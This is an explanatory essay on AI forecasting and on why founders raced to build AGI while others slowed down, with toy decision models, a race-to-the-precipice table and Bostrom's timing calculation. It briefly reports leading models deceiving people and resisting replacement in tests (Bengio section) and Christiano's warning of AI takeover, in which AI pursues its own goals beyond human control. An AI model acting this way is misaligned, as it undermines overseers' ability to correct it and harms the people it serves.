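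People who grade forecasts also tend to pick striking ones. AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". Most of the predictions that jessicata graded had overestimated AI, but she points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results. If a hundred people guess a test score and their average is right, a journalist who quotes only the ten highest guesses will conclude that people overestimate. Todd drew mostly on surveys and panels in which everyone answered the same question, which avoids this problem.

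The two records also cover different things, since Hinton and Altman were wrong about hospitals and companies, while most of Todd's examples are test scores. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Todd agrees that AI has had little effect on output and employment so far, which is what he had expected.

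Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 forecasters, made around the start of 2025, that covered both benchmark scores and public opinion. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Epoch quotes Patel's summary that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by those who expect it later.

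Revenue doesn't fit Patel's summary. The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Customers evidently find the models useful enough to pay for. But a company can take years to reorganise its work around a new tool, so AI revenue can grow quickly well before customers' output changes much.

### Whether to trust insiders

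Company leaders have a reason to give early dates, because a company that loses money while it builds data centres needs investors to believe that something enormous is coming soon. One reader of Todd's 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, commented that listening to them was like listening to tobacco executives about the safety of tobacco. Selling shares to the public strengthens the incentive to give early dates, but it also makes a wrong forecast in the offering documents legally riskier than one on a podcast. Investors can sue over misleading statements in those documents, and the protection that US law gives to many corporate forecasts doesn't cover a company's first public offering.

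Even sincere insiders can be biased as a group. Suppose a thousand equally well-informed researchers expect AGI at dates spread evenly from 2028 to 2070, and a laboratory hires the fifty who expect it soonest. Everyone at the laboratory will expect AGI by about 2030, although they know nothing that the other 950 don't. They will then work every day with colleagues who agree with them.

Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that campaigners who warned of imminent AGI to slow AI down gave the companies free publicity and convinced governments that they had to have the technology. He may be right about the effect, but a forecast can be useful to somebody and still be accurate. His complaint that these projections were "widely off the mark" fits poorly with Todd's numbers.

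Financial incentives can't explain all the early dates. Kokotajlo's group doesn't sell AI, and its forecasts are earlier than those of most founders. *AI 2027* was also among the more accurate forecasts Todd examined. He cites an estimate by Lifland and colleagues that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in that scenario. Sceptics can have financial incentives too. For example, the plans of LeCun's company depend on language models not being enough.

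The best reason to listen to insiders is that they see models before anyone else does and know the results of unpublished experiments. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to measure the company's acceleration. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders recognised the effect of scale when training a model cost $1,000 to $10,000, and forecast that it would continue up to $10 billion. It has continued so far, although he was describing the forecast years later.

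Unreleased models may give insiders less of a lead than it seems. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. A mathematician then got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. A disproof is easier to find once you know one exists, so this doesn't show that the two models were equally good. But OpenAI's announcement alone couldn't show how much better the unreleased model was.

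Forecasts about the next model deserve a lot of weight when they come from insiders, because insiders may already have tested it. Their advantage shrinks quickly for later dates. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI has seen the model of 2030, and forecasts that far ahead depend on whether current methods will keep producing improvements, which outsiders can study almost as well.

### From a good record to a date for AGI

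Correctly predicting the test scores of 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that someone can predict AGI. In the survey that Epoch analysed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the scores about equally well. As an example of how this can happen, Epoch gives Lifland and Erdil, who disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what high scores mean.

A result helps decide between two views only if they imply different probabilities for it. If Lifland's view had implied a 60% chance of today's FrontierMath score and Erdil's 50%, the score should move someone undecided between them from 50–50 to about 55–45 in favor of Lifland's. A year in which AI systems did research at Anthropic without humans would move that person much further, because Erdil expects bottlenecks to prevent it.

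In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how large a risk they saw from AI or other threats by 2100. The institute measured accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by the time of its report. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended existing trends. This favours trend-based forecasts for the next few years, but a trend in test scores doesn't show at what point AI becomes AGI.

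Good short-term forecasts can still discredit particular reasons for expecting AGI late. A researcher who expected it after 2060 because she thought machines would need until 2054 to solve a famous mathematical problem loses that reason once a machine has solved it. She may have other reasons that the proof doesn't address, such as the slow progress of robots or the lack of continual learning.

Simon and Newell's chess forecast shows the risk of reading too much into one milestone. In 1958 they wrote with their colleague Cliff Shaw that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue later succeeded, but it could only play chess. Mathematics might be a special case too. But Claude can also write software, summarise a contract and explain a joke, so its proof is better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's victory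 was.

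## Why expecting human-level AI has led founders to build it

Several founders who expected AGI soon and thought it could be disastrous still set out to build it, mostly because they thought someone would build it anyway and that it mattered who did so first. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, made this argument to Elon Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. He had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Musk answered that this was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI that December. The email became public because Musk later sued the company.

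### The "anyway" argument as a decision

Altman's reasoning (the "anyway" argument) compares building AGI with leaving it to others. Suppose a founder scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100. If her own careful laboratory builds AGI, that is worth 60. If a less careful rival builds it, that is worth 50. If nobody builds it yet, that is worth 70, because researchers and governments get more time to prepare. Her laboratory would also make its rivals hurry, which costs 2 points, so building is worth 58. If q is the chance that a rival builds AGI when she doesn't, abstaining is worth

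50q + 70(1 − q) = 70 − 20q

Building is better when q is above 0.6. If hastening the race subtracts 8 points instead of 2, q has to be above 0.9, and at 10 points building is never better, even if a rival is certain to succeed. The scores are only illustrative, but they show why "someone will do it" isn't enough reason for a founder to build. She also needs to know roughly how much sooner AGI would arrive because of her laboratory. If each year of preparation adds 4 points, a loss of 2 points means that her laboratory brings AGI forward by six months, and a loss of 8 means two years.

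She also has to choose the period q covers, because q may be much lower over ten years than over a century. In his email, Altman asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI at all. Someone who answers no could still think that abstaining would delay AI by a decade.

The calculation also assumes that a founder who tries to build AGI will build it first. A newcomer might speed up the race and then lose it. If a rival is certain to build AGI and the newcomer has a chance w of beating it, entering is worth 50 + 10w − 2, against 50 for staying out, so entering is better only if w is above 20%. Musk seems to have thought OpenAI's chances were worse than that. In an early 2018 email quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that only his car company, Tesla, could hope to "hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of being a counterweight was small, though not zero. With these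 scores, a small chance of winning doesn't justify entering unless a laboratory can make the outcome safer without winning.

### How the learning claim raises q

Someone who accepts the learning claim will usually expect more rivals to succeed. Suppose known methods are enough and ten companies can afford to use them. If each has an independent 20% chance of building AGI within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Now suppose AGI requires rare ideas, and only two other groups have people likely to think of them. At 20% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. If the founder would do 2 points of harm by hastening AGI, the founder should build in the first case and abstain in the second.

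Sutskever combined the two cases in an email to Musk and Brockman in July 2017. He wrote, much as Brockman told Congress the following year, that neural networks had only needed modern hardware. OpenAI still lacked several key ideas, but he expected researchers to find them once they had fast enough computers. He thought there might be a real chance of "waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, which would take another two to four years to find. The company therefore needed a lot of money quickly. (He also expected robotics to be completely solved within three years.)

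But the founders recruited as if rare people mattered a great deal. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that either OpenAI got the best people in the world or it would "get whipped by Deepmind". He testified in 2026 that Google co-founder Larry Page never spoke to him again after he hired Sutskever away, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. If a handful of researchers could decide who won, they could also have delayed the result by declining to take part. So a founder who hires people because she thinks they are irreplaceable can't consistently assume, when she works out q, that others would replace them.

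### DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's founders relied more on the benefits of AGI than on the "anyway" argument. Hassabis thought ideas from the brain could lead to AGI, which he planned to use to solve everything else. They also knew about the danger. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. In 2013 DeepMind showed a program that had taught itself to play seven Atari games, three of them better than people. Kahn (2020), in *Inside big tech’s quest for human-level A.I*, compares the effect on Silicon Valley to a starter's pistol. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported $650 million, and Facebook, which had also wanted it, set up its own lab under LeCun.

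Musk had invested in DeepMind and made money from its sale, but the sale alarmed him. He warned soon afterwards that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. He later testified that, in a private argument, he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports that Musk told the jury he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, an open-source nonprofit instead of a closed, for-profit company.

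For someone who thinks this badly of the likely winner, a much lower q is enough to justify building. If a rival's AGI is worth 20 points instead of 50, abstaining is worth 70 − 50q, and building is better whenever q is above 0.24.

In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and a board of five would decide what was good for the world where this wasn't obvious. Altman also had a letter ready about regulation, the one part of the plan that might have lowered q for everybody, but he proposed to hold it back until the laboratory was running. Musk's reply, reproduced in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, was "Agree on all".

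The founders soon applied the same reasoning to one another. When they discussed turning OpenAI into a company in 2017, Musk asked for initial control, which he said would change quickly. That September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to let anyone become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email, they told Altman they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk stopped the discussions within minutes of the email and left the board early the next year.

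By then the founders had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computers. When Brockman and Sutskever announced a new legal structure in 2019, they said its main purpose was to raise more capital. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the laboratory, which Musk and Altman had founded to prevent one company from dominating AI. Kahn reports that Microsoft's own research had fallen behind and that the deal brought Microsoft into a race with Google's parent company.

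### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company explained its reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. It thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe. It argued that safety researchers needed to work with models near the frontier, which are expensive to train, because some dangers might only appear in systems close to human level and some safety methods only work on large models. Anthropic admitted that building such models could speed up the AI race. It has since described itself as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

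This version of the argument holds even if Anthropic always comes second. If a rival is certain to build AGI, and Anthropic's research makes that AGI worth 54 points instead of 50, then entering is worth at least 52 after subtracting 2 points for the harm of hastening AGI. Staying out is worth 50. But the argument now depends on rivals using the research, and on hastening AGI doing less than 4 points of harm.

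Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying he would pause advanced AI if he could but that a pause wasn't realistic. By July 2026 his reasons had changed. In an interview with The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he had founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then come out of OpenAI, and that all this had accelerated AI without his intending it. Since every course seemed to lead to acceleration, he could be sad about it or "join the club". At times he even thought that if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone.

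These are two different arguments. In 2023 Musk preferred that nobody build advanced AI yet, so his case for building depended on what rivals would do. Someone who would not press the stop button scores building higher than waiting, say 75 to 70, so building is better even if q is zero. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in 2025, Musk gave a third reason, unrelated to the common good. According to Fortune (2025), he said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

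xAI is also a good example of the problem with w. Fortune (2026) reports that all 11 of Musk's original co-founders had left by May 2026 and that critics had long faulted its models for lagging behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A laboratory in that position can still add to the pressure on the leaders, but it has less chance of getting to AGI before them.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell no products until they had built a safe superintelligence, which would protect the work from commercial pressure. They also intended to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. A laboratory without products draws less attention and investment to the field than one with a popular chatbot, so it may do less to speed up the race. But in November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that he might release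 models gradually, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

### What racing does to careful teams

All these founders assumed they would stay careful once they were competing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt this. In its simple model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

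A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is shortest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins 1/n of the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such win is worth s × e more than a rival's. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε whenever the team wins, which costs ε/n on average. Gain and loss balance when

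s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety. Teams choose less safety when there are more of them, because a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, and each team wins less often when it has more rivals.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

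| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every row. Extra teams can reduce the danger in one case elsewhere in the model, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust or merging teams. Their most surprising result is that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capability. AI companies already know a good deal about this, because they publish test scores for each new model.

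The model is too simple to give real probabilities. It leaves out governments, the benefit of extra years of preparation, and the option for a team to stay out. Every team also has the same attitude to its rivals, so the model can't represent a founder who is more careful than the rest. Still, it includes the effect of a close rival on a laboratory, which the "anyway" argument leaves out. The 60 points for a careful laboratory's AGI may be right if the laboratory works alone but too high if a rival is one month behind.

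### When the most optimistic person decides

Good intentions don't solve the problem either. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any one member can act alone. Each member estimates how good the action would be, with some random error. Suppose the action's true value is −1, so nobody should take it, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person will wrongly judge the action to be good 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With ten, it is about 82%.

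Their example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat fits Altman's Manhattan Project unusually well. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When the war began, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He had acted on an "anyway" argument with too high a value for q.

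Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in such a group hold back more than their own judgement suggests. Each should ask how good the action would be if everyone else who could take it had judged it bad. In one version of their model, where good and bad actions are equally common, the only person able to act should do so if she estimates the action's value to be above zero. If two people are able to act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1.

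The curse doesn't apply neatly to OpenAI's founding, because Google was already working on AGI and Altman wasn't the only optimist. Founders also talk to one another and read the same books, so their errors aren't independent. The curse fits the release of ChatGPT better. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. Google also had a chatbot, and the journalist Brian Merchant writes in a report for the AI Now Institute that the company held back partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared an internal "code red" and hurried to catch up.

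Two companies abstained and a third went ahead within months, so founders can read this episode as evidence that q was high, which fits the "anyway" argument. But they can also read it as evidence of the harm from hastening, because the least hesitant company set the pace for all three and its release made at least one rival hurry. The same cause can therefore raise both q and the harm from hastening, although only a high q counts in favour of building.

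### The case for starting sooner

OpenAI offered a different justification in February 2023. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival of AGI and a slow takeoff, meaning that AI would improve slowly afterwards. If researchers discovered how to build AGI only after the world had made enormous numbers of chips, somebody could run it on all of them at once, and AI would improve suddenly, with little warning. Researchers call this spare capacity a compute overhang. If AGI arrived earlier, the time needed to make more chips would slow its progress, and people would have time to find and fix problems.

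Whether this works depends on how a company reaches AGI sooner. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every two years if companies spend normally and every year if they rush, counting from 2023. If AGI needs 16 times the 2023 stock, it arrives in 2031 without the rush and in 2027 with it. The stock on arrival is the same, but after a rush it keeps growing twice as fast, which makes takeoff faster. If AGI instead depends on an idea that nobody will have until 2031, the stock available when the idea arrives is 256 times the 2023 level with the rush, compared with 16 times without it. Buying more chips doesn't reduce the overhang in either case, and only finding the ideas earlier would.

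Altman's 2023 argument supported reaching AGI while chips were scarce, but he has since tried hard to make them plentiful. OpenAI also did much to start a rush for chips. Merchant reports that Microsoft provided it with $10 billion in money and computing, and that the value of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from $418 billion in 2022 to over $3 trillion in 2024. Early in 2024 Altman was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars for new chip factories. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in four years.

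Companies use nearly every chip they can get, so little capacity is idle, but they can move chips from serving customers to running AI researchers much faster than anyone can build a factory. A better defense of starting early is that early releases gave the public and governments almost four years of experience with chatbots, which they wouldn't have had if laboratories had worked in secret. This is a good argument for releasing models early, but it doesn't justify the spending. In October 2026, METR measured improvement at Anthropic at about twice the previous speed. That isn't the sudden leap that Altman feared, but it counts against the expectation that an early start would keep the takeoff slow.

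### A forecast that creates its own rivals

The "anyway" argument can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose five founders have the scores from the first example, and each thinks that each of the other four has a 40% chance of building AGI. Each calculates q as 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, and builds. If each had put the others' chances at 10% apiece, q would have been 34% and none of them would have built it. The founders' values and abilities are the same in both cases, so whether they race depends only on what they expect of one another.

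Altman could answer that the competition from Google was real. By 2015 Google owned DeepMind and had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, and both would have continued without OpenAI. This is a good answer for OpenAI's first year, but a weaker one for the companies that followed, because many of the rivals who now make AGI seem inevitable exist partly because founders had already acted on the same argument. Musk helped start OpenAI because of DeepMind, former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI in response to OpenAI and Anthropic. He is not a neutral critic of OpenAI, but when he says that founding it accelerated AI, he is also criticising his own decision.

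New laboratories may do some good simply by adding competitors. Musk and Altman feared that one company would control AGI, a danger the race model leaves out. It is harder for one person to control five companies than one, and the companies can expose one another's failures. Musk now proposes that leading laboratories get a week or two to inspect rivals' models before release, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Whether more competitors are better depends on whether a careless winner or an unaccountable one is the greater danger. Founders have tended to emphasise whichever danger justified their own company.

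### Who counts as careful

Nearly every founder did not trust the people running the previous laboratory. Musk distrusted Page, and Sutskever and Brockman worried about Musk. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports Musk's claim that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman. Musk also told the court that if his companies build the robots, "I can make sure that they're safe", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Each new founder could in principle be more careful than the last, but they can't all be the most careful, and anyone who believes he is can use that belief to justify building AI.

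A small error in this belief can change the decision. If the founder's AGI is worth 55 points instead of 60, q has to be above 0.85, rather than 0.6, to justify building. If it is worth 52, no value of q justifies building. Founders therefore need evidence that they are careful that doesn't depend on their own opinion, such as a board with the power to stop them.

OpenAI had such a board, and Altman's draft plan in November 2015 required its consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after staff and investors protested. The board hadn't accused him of building anything unsafe, but its legal power over the company proved hard to use. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, said in a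 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that Altman had once told her that company lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, and that this wasn't true. This is one witness's account, and the trial didn't settle whether it was accurate. The jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

### Founders who stood to gain

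Merchant goes further and argues that OpenAI was probably never the altruistic venture it claimed to be. Musk had business reasons to want to slow Google down, Altman gained a connection to Musk, one of the richest people in the world, and the story of a dangerous superintelligence attracted researchers, reporters and investors. Musk gave about $38 million to OpenAI, which later became a company worth about $800 billion.

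The founders' private emails support only part of this. Musk had no audience to impress when he told Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". It would also have been strange for people who mainly wanted money to start with a nonprofit, although Merchant thinks this helped with publicity and recruitment. But in their September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. This was why they hadn't objected sooner to the control Musk was asking for. The founders seem to have been sincere about the danger, but also to have let money affect how they dealt with it.

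A founder's profits don't change q, but they give outsiders a reason to check the numbers that only she can supply, especially her estimate of how careful she will be. They also give her a reason not to look for alternatives. The judge in Musk's case called it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks his lawyers described.

### Evidence that a laboratory's entry mattered

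To judge whether a laboratory made AGI arrive sooner, historians would need to know what its rivals were planning before it entered the field. The trial made many of OpenAI's emails public, but Google's 2022 plans for its chatbot matter just as much. If Google already intended to release one in 2023, ChatGPT sped up the competition by only a few months. If Google had no such plan, and increased its AI budget sharply only after the code red, the effect was much larger. Historians could make the same comparison with Microsoft's plans from before 2019. A fair estimate must also subtract any progress the leaders lost to the newcomer, since Sutskever could no longer speed up Google's research once he had moved to OpenAI.

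Independent discoveries would also help show how much one laboratory affects the timing. If several laboratories reach the same result within weeks without copying each other, removing one of them would have changed little. But a laboratory probably moved the date if its rivals take two years to reproduce its result after seeing it.

For safety, the best evidence would be a method that one laboratory invented, that rivals adopted because of its example, and that measurably reduced dangerous behaviour in their models. Anthropic can point to the policy it published in September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government had also asked AI companies for such policies before its November 2023 summit, so the order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic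 influenced the others. Records of what OpenAI and DeepMind were drafting before September 2023 would be better evidence, and so would tests of whether models became safer after the companies adopted the policies.

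## Why the same expectation has led others to slow down or stop

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect the company. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

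The same "anyway" argument had persuaded Altman to start a laboratory. Both men expected machines to match people and thought the result might be disastrous, so their forecasts can't explain why one started building and the other stopped.

Building and stopping can both make sense to the founder who scored the outcomes from 0 to 100. She gave 58 points to AGI built by her own laboratory (after subtracting the harm of making rivals hurry), 50 to AGI built by a rival, and 70 to a world where nobody builds it yet. If she is sure that a rival will succeed, she should build, but she should still prefer that everyone stop, because that scores 12 points more than winning. If she then decides that AGI is more dangerous whoever builds it, and takes 30 points off both AGI scores, a joint stop scores 42 points more than winning. Stopping alone also looks better, because she should now build only if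 a rival's chance of success is above 84%, up from 60%.

A person can, without contradiction, build AGI while campaigning for everyone to stop, or refuse to build it while thinking a joint stop is hopeless.

### People who changed their own work

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In June 2025, he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, because leading models had begun to deceive people and resist replacement in tests. LawZero is working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a powerful neural network that would estimate how likely statements are to be true but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. He hopes it could check what other companies' AI agents are about to do.

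Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the demand and let him keep the shares.

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) replies that someone who accuses companies of "gambling with our lives" should say which decisions endangered people and what the evidence is. The request is fair, though a former employee may not be free to publish the evidence.

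A resignation probably does little to slow a company that can hire a replacement, and it may even make the company less careful. If 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a risky training run, and all 20 leave, nobody is left to refuse. The benefit has to come from what the person says afterwards. That benefit may have been considerable in Coxon's case, since the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Coxon's resignation with making safety concerns mainstream just before Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress.

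### Grace's case that people can slow a technology

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and its surveys of researchers, published the essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* in December 2022. She was struck that many people who feared AI might kill everyone had hardly considered asking anyone to build it more slowly. They assumed nobody could stop a technology with so much economic value.

She answered with a list of valuable technologies that people have held back. Biologists paused some experiments on recombined DNA in the 1970s until they agreed on safety rules. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic engineering of babies, although a country might gain an advantage from them and no worldwide treaty forbids them. A Chinese court sent a scientist to prison after he edited the genes of embryos that became babies.

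These examples show that restraint sometimes happens, but it is harder with AI than in most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year from AI by July 2026, and nobody was earning that much from cloned babies. A company can also improve an AI model in private, whereas a cloned child would be hard to hide.

Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race in the usual sense. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. This may not be true if the winner's own machine could destroy the winner. Suppose two countries each value winning at 100, losing at 40, holding back together at 60 and a disaster at 0, and that each wins half the time if both race. One country racing alone can take more care, so the chance of disaster is lower. One country's average results are then:

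| The other country | This country | Low danger (10% if both race, 5% if one does) | High danger (80% if both race, 50% if one does) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 63 | 14 |
| Races | Holds back | 38 | 20 |
| Holds back | Races | 95 | 50 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |

Each country should race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty to hold back. The countries want the same things in both cases, so persuading a rival government that the danger is high could work as well as an enforceable agreement. Grace thought that people had given up on persuasion too early. The rival's leaders would have to actually believe it, though, because a leader who privately thinks the danger is 10% will race while telling the other side that it is 80%.

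### What Bostrom's model trades off

Slowing AI down might be a mistake even if it is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper that considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die anyway without some great medical advance.

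His simplest calculation assumes that an average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep people healthy enough to die only as often as healthy twenty-year-olds do now, they would live for about 1,400 years on average. Building superintelligence would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Waiting a few years is a third choice, and a stripped-down version of the trade-off shows when it pays. Let p be the chance of disaster if people launch superintelligence today, k the share of that risk that another year of safety work would remove, and m the chance that a person dies of other causes during the year. Waiting another year is worth it as long as

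k × p > m × (1 − p)

The left side is the reduction in risk, and the right side is the chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have gone well. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If p starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting reduces the risk by 2 percentage points, while the chance of dying and missing a good launch is 0.6%. People should wait ten years, by which time the risk is about 7% and the two sides balance. If safety work removes half the risk each year, they should wait only four years, because the risk soon becomes small. If it removes a hundredth, they shouldn't wait at all.

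The answer also depends on whose interests count. For an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year, waiting does more harm than good from the start. A 20-year-old with a 0.1% chance should want to wait almost 30 years. Anyone who gives equal weight to people not yet born should accept a far longer delay, since extinction would prevent them from ever living. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on this view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

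His full model adds differences in the quality of life, a preference for sooner over later, and extra concern for people who are worse off. For many settings, the best policy in the model is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. Safety researchers learn most from the system they have to make safe, so k should be highest just before the launch. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a similar reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He compares studying the dangers of 2023's models to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

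One weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient decides for themselves whether to have an operation, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people. The model also assumes that only superintelligence can give people long lives. If researchers could make much of the same medical progress with today's AI, waiting would do less harm than the formula implies.

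### Christiano's warning about the next year

Bostrom's preferred moment for a pause may also be the worst time to attempt one, for a reason Paul Christiano gave in November 2026. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, led AI safety work at a US government agency until this year, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that if a company built a very powerful model and then held it back for safety, there would be "a good chance" of the model being stolen. The thief would then be level with the company and probably less careful, so the company could no longer safely wait.

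He had set out the danger in three public lectures that month. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could not stop them. He thinks the chance would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He admits that his figures are only his judgement, because they cannot be derived from any model or past record.

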